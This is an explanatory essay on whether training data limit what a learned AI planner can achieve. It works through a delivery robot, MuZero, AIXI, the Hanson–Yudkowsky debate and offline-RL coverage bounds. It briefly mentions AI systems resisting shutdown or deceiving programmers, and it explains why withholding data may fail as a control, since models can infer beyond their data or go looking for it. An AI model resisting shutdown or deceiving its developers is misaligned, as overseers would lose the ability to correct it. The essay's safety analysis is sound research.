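# Does Training Data Set the Limits of an AI Planner?

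## The planner, the world model and the learning procedure

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by first predicting their results. A chess program plans by looking several moves ahead, and a navigation system by comparing routes. In older systems, programmers wrote down the knowledge needed for this, such as how a bishop moves or which streets meet. Many newer systems learn it from data, so one general search method can serve very different tasks. The source of that generality matters for AI safety because a developer who wants to limit what a system can pursue needs to know which part to limit.

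A system of this kind has three parts. The *planner* compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and picks one. The *world model* is the learned part that predicts what is likely to follow from an action in a given situation. The *learning procedure*, which consists of a training algorithm and the architecture it trains, turns data into a world model. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of actions, this arrangement is usually called "model-based". *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as estimating a model from all the data collected, then using that estimate in a standard planning calculation.

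### A delivery robot

An example town has six street corners in two rows. From west to east, the northern corners are Mill, School and Clinic, and the southern corners are Depot, Bakery and Market. A delivery robot can try to move north, east, south or west from any corner. A move normally brings it to the next corner, but a crowd or a closed crossing sometimes keeps it where it is. If it tries to move off the edge of town, it always stays where it is. Over a few weeks, an operator has the robot try every move at every corner ten times, and a log records where it started, what it tried and where it ended up. The log has 240 entries, ten for each of the 24 pairs of corner and move.

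The learning procedure only counts. For each pair it divides the number of times the robot arrived at a given corner by the number of times it tried the move:

$$\hat{T}(s,a,s') = \frac{\mathrm{count}(s,a,s')}{N}$$

Here *s* is the corner where the robot starts, *a* the move, *s'* the corner where it ends up, and *N* the number of trials, in this case ten. The formula appears in this form in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025). "Certainty equivalence" means planning on the estimated table as though it were true. Counting has a statistical justification because, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, it gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the probabilities under which the logged data would have been most likely.

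The resulting table is the robot's world model. These seven rows matter for a delivery from the Depot to the Clinic:

| Corner | Move | Next corner | Arrivals in 10 trials | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | east | Bakery | 10 | 1.0 |
| Depot | north | Mill | 9 | 0.9 |
| Mill | east | School | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bakery | north | School | 5 | 0.5 |
| Bakery | east | Market | 9 | 0.9 |
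| School | east | Clinic | 10 | 1.0 |
| Market | north | Clinic | 8 | 0.8 |

In the trials that fell short of ten, the robot stayed put.

Now a parcel has to go from the Depot to the Clinic, which is three moves away. The planner lists every sequence of three moves, 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them, and uses the table to compute the probability that the robot stands at the Clinic after the third. Sixty-one sequences score zero, because they do not lead there. The other three are the real routes:

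- east, east, north: 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- north, east, east: 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.63
- east, north, east: 1.0 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50

The planner picks the route through the Market, and the robot drives east. At the Bakery, the planner can rerun the whole calculation from the robot's new position, so if a street is blocked, the robot loses a move but can still make the delivery.

Suppose the parcel is for the School instead. The robot can get there in two moves, and "north, east" scores 0.63 against 0.50 for "east, north", so it now sets off north. The table is unchanged because it records what follows each move, not where the parcel should go. The planner combines the table with whatever goal the operator supplies.

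Trying every sequence is feasible only because the town is tiny. *Model-Based Methods*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a more practical learner that keeps the same kind of counts and divides the labor in the same way. After each real move it updates the counts, then spends the time before the next move on value iteration, which calculates the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.

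### A second town and a missing district

If the robot moves to a town with different streets, the operator collects a new log, and the learning procedure counts its entries to produce a new table. The planner's code stays the same because it takes a table, a starting corner and a destination as inputs and contains no information about particular streets. The planner plans about as well in the second town as in the first, provided the new log is as thorough.

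If the first town's table is loaded in the second town instead, the planner still returns routes with probabilities, just as quickly, but for streets that don't exist there. So the planner's code and the learning procedure carried over to the new town, but the table did not. This example alone does not establish that the learning procedure is what makes the robot general. The robot also needs the planner to find a route using the second town's table of predictions, and neither piece of code is of any use there without that town's log.

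Suppose that in the first town the robot never entered the eastern district while the operator was collecting the log. The log then has no trials at the Market or the Clinic, and no trials of the two moves that lead into the district, east from the Bakery and east from the School, so ten of the 24 pairs have no data. For these pairs the formula divides zero by zero, and somebody has to decide what the table should contain.

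The third edition of *Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) recommends either leaving out the untried pairs or adding artificial counts to avoid dividing by zero. If the planner leaves out the untried pairs, it fails to find a route to the Clinic, but the failure is visible because all 64 sequences score zero and it has no reason to prefer any of them.

Another option is to fill the gap with a default. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) gives the example of assuming that every next state is equally probable, which here means one chance in six for each corner. No logged move ends at the Clinic, so a sequence can score above zero only if its last move is untried, and the best possible score is 1/6. Four sequences get this score. One is "east, north, east", a real route that works half the time. The other three each lose a move to the edge of town ("east,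 south, east" is one) and cannot reach the Clinic in three moves at all. The actual best route, "east, east, north", scores only 1/18. The planner searched thoroughly and made no arithmetical mistake, but it relied on guessed probabilities, and its output looks the same as when the table was good.

The default can also be optimistic. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes R-MAX, an algorithm that assigns every pair the highest possible reward until the system has tried it a set number of times. A robot that plans with such a table goes straight into the eastern district and collects the missing data. This works only if the learning procedure is still running and nothing keeps the robot out. A developer could choose to stop the learning or block the robot's access.

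### Reach, coverage and consequentialist capability

The *reach* of a planner is the set of situations and goals for which its chosen actions work. With the full log, the robot can deliver from any corner to any other, which makes 30 combinations of start and destination. If the log leaves out the eastern district, the robot can deliver only between the four western corners, which makes 12 combinations. It may still occasionally get a parcel to the Clinic by luck, but that doesn't count as reach.

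*Coverage* is how well the training data include the situations and actions that a plan would pass through. It describes the data, not the planner's behavior, and it depends on the plan. For example, the incomplete log fully covers the trip from the Depot to the School but has no data on the last leg to the Clinic. Coverage also comes in degrees. If the robot had tried each move once instead of ten times, every entry in the table would be 0 or 1, and the crossing north of the Bakery, which works about half the time, would look either always open or always closed.

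With a counting table, reach follows coverage closely, because the procedure fills each entry separately. Ten trials of driving east from the Depot add nothing to the entry for driving east from the Bakery. A person would guess from the layout of the western streets that the eastern ones probably continue the pattern. A neural network may do something similar, because it makes all its predictions with one shared set of adjustable numbers. How far it can do so is a large part of the difference between real systems and the robot.

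*Consequentialist capability* is skill at choosing actions for their predicted results, whatever the goal. The term comes from ethics but has no moral meaning here. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies by their predicted consequences. By this definition, a chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist in a narrow domain. The entry contrasts it with humans, who can link domains: they can choose a chess move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, and use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

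The distinction matters for safety because, according to Arbital's entry, dangerous strategies such as resisting shutdown or deceiving programmers arise from some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant domains. The delivery robot is consequentialist in a small way, but its table has no entry for an off switch. None of its 64 sequences can therefore include disabling one, and a longer search over the same table would not change that. It is much less clear whether this holds for systems that infer, generalize or read instructions while they work.

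### MuZero and language models

The question arises from MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) applied one search method and one training method to three board games and 57 Atari video games, without giving the program the rules. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that did have the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on the Atari games as a group. In the published pseudocode, which the GitHub user ipsec reposted as *MuZero pseudocode*, a single routine takes a configuration for a game and returns a trained network. The configurations differ in, for example, the number of possible moves (362 for Go, 4,672 for chess) and the number of simulated lines of play per decision (800 for board games, 50 for Atari). Each game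 had its own training run and its own network, and a network trained on Go has no output that represents a chess move. In the *Nature* version, *MuZero*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) presented the work as a significant step in the pursuit of general-purpose algorithms, a description that fits the shared code but not the individual trained networks.

MuZero's parts are less separate than the robot's. Its network predicts the reward, the value of the position and the best move to play, rather than the next board or screen. The value and move predictions steer the search, so part of the planner's skill is learned. The network also depends on the search, because it trains on games that MuZero played using search and learns to match the search's choices. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that in Go, raising the thinking time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move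 added more than 1,000 points of Elo, the rating scale for players. That is roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. In the Atari games, the gains from more search were small and leveled off at around 100 simulations.

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero agents on video game levels not seen in training and on new tasks for a simulated robot arm. The methods that improved performance on unseen levels, including planning, helped less with the new tasks. This may be partly because the goal is built into what MuZero's network learns, whereas the delivery robot's table holds no destinations. The robot can plan for a new goal without more data, but it needs a log from a new town before it can plan there. A planner can therefore extend to new goals but not new environments, or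 the reverse, depending on what the learning procedure trains the model to predict.

MuZero also played Atari games well with one simulation, when it followed the network's first choice of move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had by then internalized the benefits of search. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take this merging much further. Developers train one neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then train it further on tasks and human feedback. The result has no separate table or search routine. The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold both what the network has learned about a town's streets and whatever skill it has at comparing routes. Asked for directions, it may write out several routes, estimate each and choose one, using the planner and the world model together in that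 text. The learning procedure is also only partly a separate program, since a trained model can learn a new street map from its prompt without any change to its weights.

It is also hard to tell from the outside when such a model is planning. Arbital uses "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that behave as if they chose actions for their results but make no explicit forecast, such as a Pong player that repeats whatever won before. A language model could write fluent directions with or without such a forecast. An engineer can delete the eastern district from the robot's log without changing the planner's code, but removing text from a language model's training data may remove facts, some of its skill at planning, or both.

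Was the system general because of the planner, which ran unchanged in every town and every game, or because of the learning procedure, which built a new world model for each? Would limiting the training data limit the planner?

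## The argument step by step

Five steps lead from the success of planners like MuZero to the idea that a developer could limit a planner through its training data:

1. One search routine serves many domains.
2. If the search routine stays the same, a system is competent only in domains for which it has a trained world model.
3. So the learning procedure is what produces competence in a new domain.
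4. The learning procedure produces competence only where data supply it.
5. So the data fix the planner's reach, and whoever controls the data can bound it.

The first two steps describe existing systems fairly well. MuZero used the same search routine for all its games, though with some changes in settings. Step 2 leaves out world models that people write by hand, such as the rules of chess that AlphaZero's programmers gave it. Steps 3 and 5 are inferences that go beyond what the earlier steps support.

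### How much credit the planner deserves

Step 3 relies on a comparison in which the planner stays the same, the training changes, and competence changes with it. The delivery robot shows what this comparison leaves out. Suppose the robot must commit to three moves at the Depot and end up at the Clinic. If the log has no data on the eastern district and the planner leaves out the untried moves, all 64 sequences again score zero, so it picks one at random. The chances of a successful delivery are then:

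| | Full log | Log without the eastern district |
|---|---|---|
| Planner compares all 64 sequences | 72% | 2.9% |
| Robot picks a sequence at random | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The 2.9% is the average over all 64 sequences, (0.72 + 0.63 + 0.50) / 64. Comparing the two cells in the top row suggests that the log makes all the difference, and comparing the two cells under "Full log" suggests the same about the planner. The robot needs both to do better than chance.

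The comparison raises another problem for step 3. Only the log differed between towns, while the planner and the learning procedure's code stayed the same. If staying the same means that the planner contributes little, then the learning procedure also contributes little.

This is easy to miss because "transfers" can mean several things. It can mean that engineers reuse the code in a new domain, which works equally well for the planner and the learning procedure. It can mean that they reuse the trained weights, which works for a language model that both translates and writes programs, but not for the robot's table or MuZero's networks. Or it can mean that a system is competent in a new domain without further training, as MuZero agents were to some extent on video game levels they had never seen.

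The evidence for steps 1 to 3 is mostly about reusing code. Step 5 is about competence without new training, because a developer who withholds data on a domain wants to know whether the system will be competent there anyway. Evidence that a learning procedure works in many domains when given data from each does not answer this question.

So step 3 is right about what makes the difference between domains once the planner is in place, but it does not show that the planner adds nothing. MuZero played Go better when given more time per move, and that gain came from search alone because the trained network stayed the same.

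### Learning and competence

Some of the strongest support for step 3 comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that the standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. These definitions, from the mathematician I. J. Good's in the 1960s to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's in 2014, describe a machine that outperforms people at intellectual tasks. But people call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. The two abilities normally go together in a person, though an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems.

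AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. They train a system, stop the training, and release a fixed version that continues to perform. They can also pool the experience of many copies, train on it, and send the result to every copy. Drexler thought this separation mattered for control, because people who assume that competence always comes with learning will also assume that a very capable system must keep changing and may therefore be unstable.

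This distinction leads to step 4. In a talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) said it was very plausible that general learning algorithms would arrive, and that the question would then be what information and competencies developers train them on. He had already proposed in 2015 that AI systems be controlled partly through what they learn.

Drexler later returned to the 2019 report in light of large language models. He wrote that these models strengthened the distinction because they learn a great deal from text without acting. But he had expected separate specialized systems for separate services, and language models showed that one general system could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. This makes step 5 harder to apply, because when one training run gives a model competence in hundreds of domains, it is hard to tell which data produced which skill.

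### A fixed planner with a universal predictor

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned a similar division of labor into a mathematical theory. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described an ideal agent called AIXI. In each cycle the agent chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward, and it aims for the largest total reward. If it knew the probabilities that govern its environment, which Hutter writes as *μ*, choosing the best action would only be a matter of calculation. Since *μ* is usually unknown, Hutter keeps the calculation and replaces *μ* with *ξ*, a weighted mixture of all the environments that a computer program could generate. The agent then picks its action as follows:

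$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k}\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V^{pq}$$

Here *y<sub>k</sub>* is the action in cycle *k*, and *p* is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose next action is *y<sub>k</sub>*. Each *q* is a program that generates a possible environment, *ℓ(q)* is its length in bits, and *V<sup>pq</sup>* is the reward the policy would collect in that environment from now on. The sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has observed so far.

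The weights favor short programs, so one that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The sum starts with every program, and each new observation removes the programs that would have produced something else. Hutter showed that the mixture's predictions converge on the true probabilities for any environment that a program can generate. The two maximizations, which are the planner, stay the same whether the agent is playing chess or driving a car, and only the sum adapts to the environment.

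This is the clearest case for step 3, but AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it plans perfectly and cannot show how much planning matters when computation is scarce. Hutter also described a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Its computation time grows as *t*·2*<sup>l</sup>*, where *t* is the time limit and *l* the length limit, so every extra bit of length doubles the computation time. He also noted that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car. A planner with the rules of chess needs only computation, while a driver also needs to know a great deal about roads and other people.

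AIXI also complicates step 4, which treats data as something the learning procedure simply receives. An agent's choices partly determine what data it gets, so the planner also affects what the agent learns. Hutter's "HeavenHell" example has two possible environments and two actions. In one environment, choosing action 0 in the first cycle brings a reward in every later cycle, and choosing action 1 never brings any. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess, and it can never recover from a wrong guess. A system that only predicts does not have this problem, because its predictions don't change what it sees next. Hutter therefore found that the strong guarantees he could prove for universal prediction have no equivalent for agents that act.

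In AIXI, the planner and the predictor are separate terms in a formula. Trained systems may have no such boundary. An engineer could replace the delivery robot's planner and table with one long list that gives the planner's choice of move for every corner, destination and number of moves left. The robot would drive exactly as before. The entry for the trip from the Depot to the Clinic would be "east", a choice that depends on facts about several streets and on a comparison of routes, so nobody could take out the street map and leave the planning, or the reverse. An engineer could, at least in principle, do the same to any system with a separate planner and predictor, so good planning is not evidence that a system has separate parts.

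Step 3 loses much of its meaning for a system like this, because it has no separate planner to hold fixed. The system still depends on data, though. If the log has no entries for the eastern district, the engineer cannot work out the list's entries for trips there.

### Architecture or accumulated knowledge

People were arguing about where competence comes from long before MuZero. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, began a long debate on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether a single AI system might quickly become more capable than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought it might, because a few deep insights into the architecture of thinking could make a system far better at learning everything else. Hanson thought most competence comes from accumulated knowledge, which he called content.

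In a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson drew on the experience of Douglas Lenat, who had built a self-improving program called EURISKO. According to Hanson, Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. If Lenat was right, it is hard to separate the learning procedure from its data, because a system that has learned more also learns faster.

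The two men debated again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky argued, among other things, that humans completely dominate chimpanzees because they have a better mental architecture. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that the main human advantage was culture, which lets people collect insights and pass them on. He expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and little from new architecture.

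Yudkowsky's side agrees with step 3 that the learning procedure deserves most of the credit, but expects a good enough procedure to need little help from human knowledge. Hanson's side fits step 4, because it holds that a learner without the accumulated content will be incompetent however good its design.

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again in 2017, after DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and then played better than the versions that used it. He took this as evidence that accumulated knowledge was a weaker barrier than Hanson supposed.

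Yudkowsky also conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He suggested that someone who still sided with Hanson would have to assume that the wider world holds many facts that even a very fast AI would find hard to learn. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if it is false, and urged people to write it down and look out for evidence against it. A developer who hopes to limit a planner by withholding data relies on much the same assumption.

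Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools, such as sorting and linear regression, that beat people at specific tasks. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and as little evidence about systems as broad as the whole economy. He expected those systems to need complicated combinations of many tools.

Their exchange bears on step 4. AlphaGo Zero did learn from data, but it produced the data itself by playing, with search choosing the moves, so withholding human games did not limit it. This was possible because everything about good play follows from the rules of Go, which the program had. The delivery robot, however, cannot work out by calculation whether the crossing north of the Bakery is open. Someone has to tell it, or it has to go and look. Step 4 is therefore much stronger for facts about the world than for skills that a system can practice on its own,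 and a developer who controls only the data collected by people does not control the data the system produces or gathers itself.

Later AI systems supported each man on some points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a retrospective published on the forum LessWrong, scored the debate's predictions after GPT-4 appeared. It favored Yudkowsky on Cyc, since language models had far surpassed it without its hand-written facts. It favored Hanson on computing power, which had mattered much more than Yudkowsky expected. On the importance of human content, it leaned slightly toward Hanson, because language models train on a large share of everything people have written. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 authors for the section on data, more than for the section on architecture.

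In the comments, some readers disagreed with the scoring, and the retrospective called the question of content too unclear for either man to claim victory. Language models do fit steps 3 and 4 taken together. A general learning procedure did what Lenat's team had tried to do by hand, but it needed an enormous amount of human writing.

### Why one learning procedure can serve many domains

The no-free-lunch theorems, proved in the 1990s, are a mathematical objection to the idea of a general learning procedure. All learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible problem. For yes-or-no questions, that average is 50% correct.

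The robot's missing district, which has ten untried moves, illustrates the theorem. If each move either works or doesn't, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible districts. One learning procedure guesses that the eastern streets continue the pattern of the western ones, and another guesses the opposite for every move. Each procedure gets all ten moves right in one possible district and all ten wrong in another, and averages five right across all 1,024. If every district is equally likely, the log from the western streets doesn't help predict which eastern moves work.

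Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argued that this average has little to do with real problems. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Data with a regular pattern have shorter programs than random data of the same size. Nearly all possible data are close to random, since at most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. By contrast, when the team used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image collections and tables, most shrank to well below the size that random labels would need.

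Neural networks also favor simple patterns, even on data very different from the kind they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel per column. They trained convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, on these images. The networks predicted well even though the images had none of the spatial structure that the design exploits.

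The team also measured the probability that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to various number sequences. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, comes from the short formula (2 + *i*) × *i*, where *i* counts up from zero. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer. Even GPT-2 networks with random weights, which had seen no data, produced simple sequences more often than expected by chance.

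A skeptic could answer that engineers still choose a suitable architecture for each problem, so there isn't really one learning procedure. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that a program could make this choice. If it picked the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples, it would misjudge the chosen model's accuracy by less than 3.4 percentage points, with more than 99% confidence.

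They also noted that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, spend a bounded amount of computation on each input. This limit rules out many simple algorithms that would generalize well, and they suggested letting the networks compute for longer on harder problems. A planner is one way to do that, so the limit is another reason not to credit the learning procedure alone.

### The missing premise

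The simplicity bias supports step 3 because it explains how one learning procedure can work in so many domains. It is also the main problem for step 5. The bias helps a network learn by leading it to extend patterns to cases it has not seen. A network that favors simple continuations will predict 24 after 0, 3, 8, 15, whether or not that sequence was in its training data. Given a log of the western streets, it may well predict that the eastern ones follow the same grid. In the real town that prediction would be roughly right, and the planner could reach the Clinic without any logged trips to the district.

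Step 5 therefore needs a premise missing from the list, that the model does not make correct predictions beyond what its data cover. This gap is easy to miss because "supply" in step 4 is ambiguous. If data supply competence only in the situations they contain, the premise holds and step 5 follows. If they also supply whatever a learner can infer from them, the planner's limits depend on how much the learner can infer, which can't be determined from a list of the training data.

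The premise is true by construction for the robot's counting table, where each entry comes from its own trials. It would also be true of any learner if all 1,024 districts were equally likely. The no-free-lunch theorems and the missing premise both describe a world in which nothing a system has seen bears on what it hasn't. Machine learning would work poorly in such a world, while restricting training data would work well. Real data have enough structure for a general learning procedure to exist, and the same structure lets models infer things that developers left out of the training data.

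This does not mean that a model will always fill a gap correctly. Goldblum and colleagues used a bound of this form, which holds with probability 1 − *δ*:

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

*R(h)* is the model's error rate on new examples, *R̂(h)* is its error rate on the *n* training examples, and *K(h)* is its length in bits after compression. If a model compresses to 1,000 bits and has 50,000 training examples, the two error rates differ by at most 8.4 percentage points, with 99% confidence. At 10,000 bits the margin is 26 points. But the bound applies only if the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Trips in the eastern district don't come from the same source as a log of the western streets, so a developer can't use the bound to judge whether the model's guesses there are right or wrong.

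Step 5 would be open to objection even if a model never predicted correctly beyond its training data, because a planner can get information after training. AIXI has no training phase and learns from every observation for as long as it runs. A language model can learn from its prompt, and if the operator gives the robot a list of the eastern streets, the gap in the original log no longer matters.

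## How data coverage bounds a planner

A learned model is rarely exact, even where it has data. After ten trials, the robot's table puts the probability for the crossing north of the Bakery at 0.5, but the true value could easily be 0.4 or 0.6. In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh worked out how much such errors can mislead a planner. Much of the theory of how data limits a planner builds on their result, known as the simulation lemma.

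### How one-step errors add up

Suppose a plan lasts *H* steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its value, the total reward it earns on average, lies between 0 and *H*. Suppose also that the planner knows the rewards exactly, but at each step the model's prediction of what comes next is off by at most *e*. This error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. If the model gives a crossing a 0.7 chance of being open and the true chance is 0.5, the distance is 0.2.

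To see how far the predicted value can be from the true one, start with the model's predictions at every step and replace them with the true probabilities one step at a time. Replacing step 1 shifts at most a fraction *e* of the probability from some next situations to others. There are *H* − 1 steps of reward still to come, so this changes the value by at most *e*(*H* − 1). Replacing step 2 changes it by at most *e*(*H* − 2), and so on. The last step has nothing after it, so replacing it changes nothing. The total is

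$$|\hat{V} - V| \le e\,[(H-1)+(H-2)+\dots+1+0] = \frac{eH(H-1)}{2}$$

where *V* is the plan's true value and *V̂* the value the model predicts. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the gap into one error per step in the same way.

For a 20-step plan, the sum in brackets is 190. If *e* is 0.01, the prediction is off by at most 1.9 out of a possible 20, which is accurate enough for many purposes. If *e* is 0.1, the limit is 19, which is too large to be useful. The limit also loosens as plans get longer. At *e* = 0.01, a 40-step plan can be off by 7.8, or about 20% of its maximum value, compared with 10% for a 20-step plan. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* notes that errors in predicted rewards do less harm. They do not change which states the plan is predicted to reach, so an error of 0.01 per step adds at most 0.2 over 20 steps.

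The formula overstates the damage when *e* is large, because it lets the model misplace another tenth of the probability at every step, even after most of it has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead tracked how much of the probability the model still has in the right place. At least a fraction 1 − *e* of it survives each step, which leads to a lower limit:

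$$|\hat{V} - V| \le H - \frac{1-(1-e)^H}{e}$$

For 20 steps, this limit is 1.8 at *e* = 0.01 and 11.2 at *e* = 0.1. Lobel and Parr also gave an example that reaches the limit exactly, so no tighter limit is possible. In the example, the real system stays in one situation forever and earns 1 point per step. In the model, each step carries a probability *e* of falling into a situation where the system earns nothing and cannot leave. At *e* = 0.1, the model predicts 8.8 points over 20 steps, but the system actually earns 20. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees have to come from changing what a model learns to get right, since sharper analysis of the same errors will not help.

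These limits apply to the predicted value of one plan. When a planner chooses among many plans, its choice can fall short of the best plan by up to twice as much, because the model can predict too low a value for the best plan and too high a value for the one the planner picks. For example, the robot's table gives the route through the Market a 0.72 chance of success and the route through the Mill 0.63. Suppose the true chance of getting north from the Market is 0.7, not 0.8, and the true chance of getting east from the Mill is 0.8, not 0.7. Then the Market route succeeds 63% of the time and the Mill route 72%, so the planner picks the worse one. For the 20-step plan with *e* = 0.01, the planner's choice can fall short by up to 3.8 points.

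### Why a low average error is not enough

In the lemma, *e* is the model's worst-case error over every situation and action. A developer can usually measure only the model's average error on data like its training data, and the two can be very different.

Other versions of the lemma use average error. The one in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages over the situations that the model predicts the plan would pass through. Another, given in the survey, averages over the data but adds a term for how much the plan differs from the behavior that produced the data. That term is hard to keep small, because planners are usually used to find better plans than the ones in the data.

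Suppose the robot has to cross a road with eleven crossings. The main crossing is open 90% of the time, and it was open in exactly 90 of its 100 logged trials. Each of the ten side crossings is open half the time, but the robot tried each only once, so the table lists each one as always open or always closed. The model's error is zero for the main crossing and 0.5 for each side crossing, which averages less than 0.05 over the 110 entries in the log.

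The planner picks the crossing with the highest estimate. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one side crossing was open on its only trial, which gives that crossing an estimate of 1.0, above the main crossing's 0.9. So the planner almost always sends the robot to a side crossing, where it gets across half the time instead of nine times out of ten. The average error was under 0.05, but the estimate for the chosen plan is off by 0.5.

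If there were only one side crossing, the planner would make this mistake half the time. With more options to compare, it is more likely to find one that the model overrates. A more thorough search therefore does not make up for a poor model and can make the result worse.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) divides a planner's losses into three parts. The first, spurious correlation, comes from the effect just described. The second, intrinsic uncertainty, comes from having too little data about the best plan. The third, optimization error, arises when the planner fails to find the plan its own model rates highest. A better planner can reduce the optimization error, but no method can eliminate the intrinsic uncertainty, because the information is missing from the data.

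### Pessimistic planning and the coverage coefficient

Offline reinforcement learning studies systems that must learn from a fixed log and cannot collect more data, for example because experimenting on patients would be dangerous. A developer who hopes to limit a planner through its training data wants to put the planner in the same position.

A common remedy for spurious correlation is pessimistic planning. The planner subtracts a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty for estimates based on fewer trials. One standard penalty, for 95% confidence, is √(ln 20 / (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of trials. This is 0.12 for the main crossing and 1.22 for a side crossing. The main crossing then scores 0.78, and even a side crossing that was open on its only trial scores −0.22, so the planner chooses the main crossing.

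How well this works depends on what the log contains. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measured this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here *d\*(s,a)* is the share of time the best plan spends taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *μ(s,a)* is the share of the data that records that action in that situation. The coefficient is 1 if the data come from an expert who always followed the best plan, and it grows as the situations and actions in that plan become rarer in the data.

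In the robot's full log, each of the 24 pairs of corner and move makes up 1/24 of the entries. The route through the Market has three moves, so if nothing goes wrong the robot spends a third of its time on each, and the coefficient is (1/3) / (1/24) = 8. In the log without the eastern district, two of those three moves have no entries, so the formula divides by zero and the coefficient is infinite. For a trip to the School, the same incomplete log gives a coefficient of 7, because it covers 14 pairs and the route uses two of them.

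Many earlier analyses required the data to cover every plan, including bad ones, and the algorithms they studied could fail badly on narrower data such as human demonstrations. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that a pessimistic method needs good data only on the best plan. When the task is a single choice among several options, the method's loss is roughly proportional to √(*C\**/*N*), where *C\** is larger when the log covers the best option less well and *N* is the number of entries in the log. If coverage is a quarter as good, the method needs four times as many entries for the same guarantee. For plans with many steps, the loss also grows with the number of situations and steeply with the length of the plan.

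They also proved lower limits on the loss of any method, and those limits grow with the coefficient too. But if there is a single choice to make and the best option accounts for more than half of the log, copying the most frequent choice works better than pessimism.

Pessimism can remove the spurious correlation but not the uncertainty about the best plan. According to *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the remaining loss is at most twice the uncertainty added up along the best plan's path, with later steps counting for less. For a pessimistic planner with a fixed log, this is close to step 5 of the argument, that the data determine what the planner can achieve. If the log has no data on the eastern streets, such a planner avoids them.

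But pessimism is the developer's choice, and an optimistic planner such as R-MAX seeks out gaps in the data. Also, an upper limit on loss guarantees that a planner will do well when coverage is good. A developer who withholds data needs proof that the planner will do badly when coverage is poor, which the upper limit doesn't provide.

### Two towns that fit the same log

The log without the eastern district has 140 entries, none of them for the School–Clinic crossing or the Market–Clinic crossing. Two possible towns differ only at these crossings. In one, the School–Clinic crossing is permanently closed and the route through the Market works. In the other, the Market–Clinic crossing is permanently closed and the routes through the School work.

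Both towns would produce this log with the same probability, so no learning procedure can determine from the log alone which town the robot is in. If the robot has to commit to a route at the Depot, any route it chooses will fail in one of the two towns, and choosing at random only spreads the failures over both.

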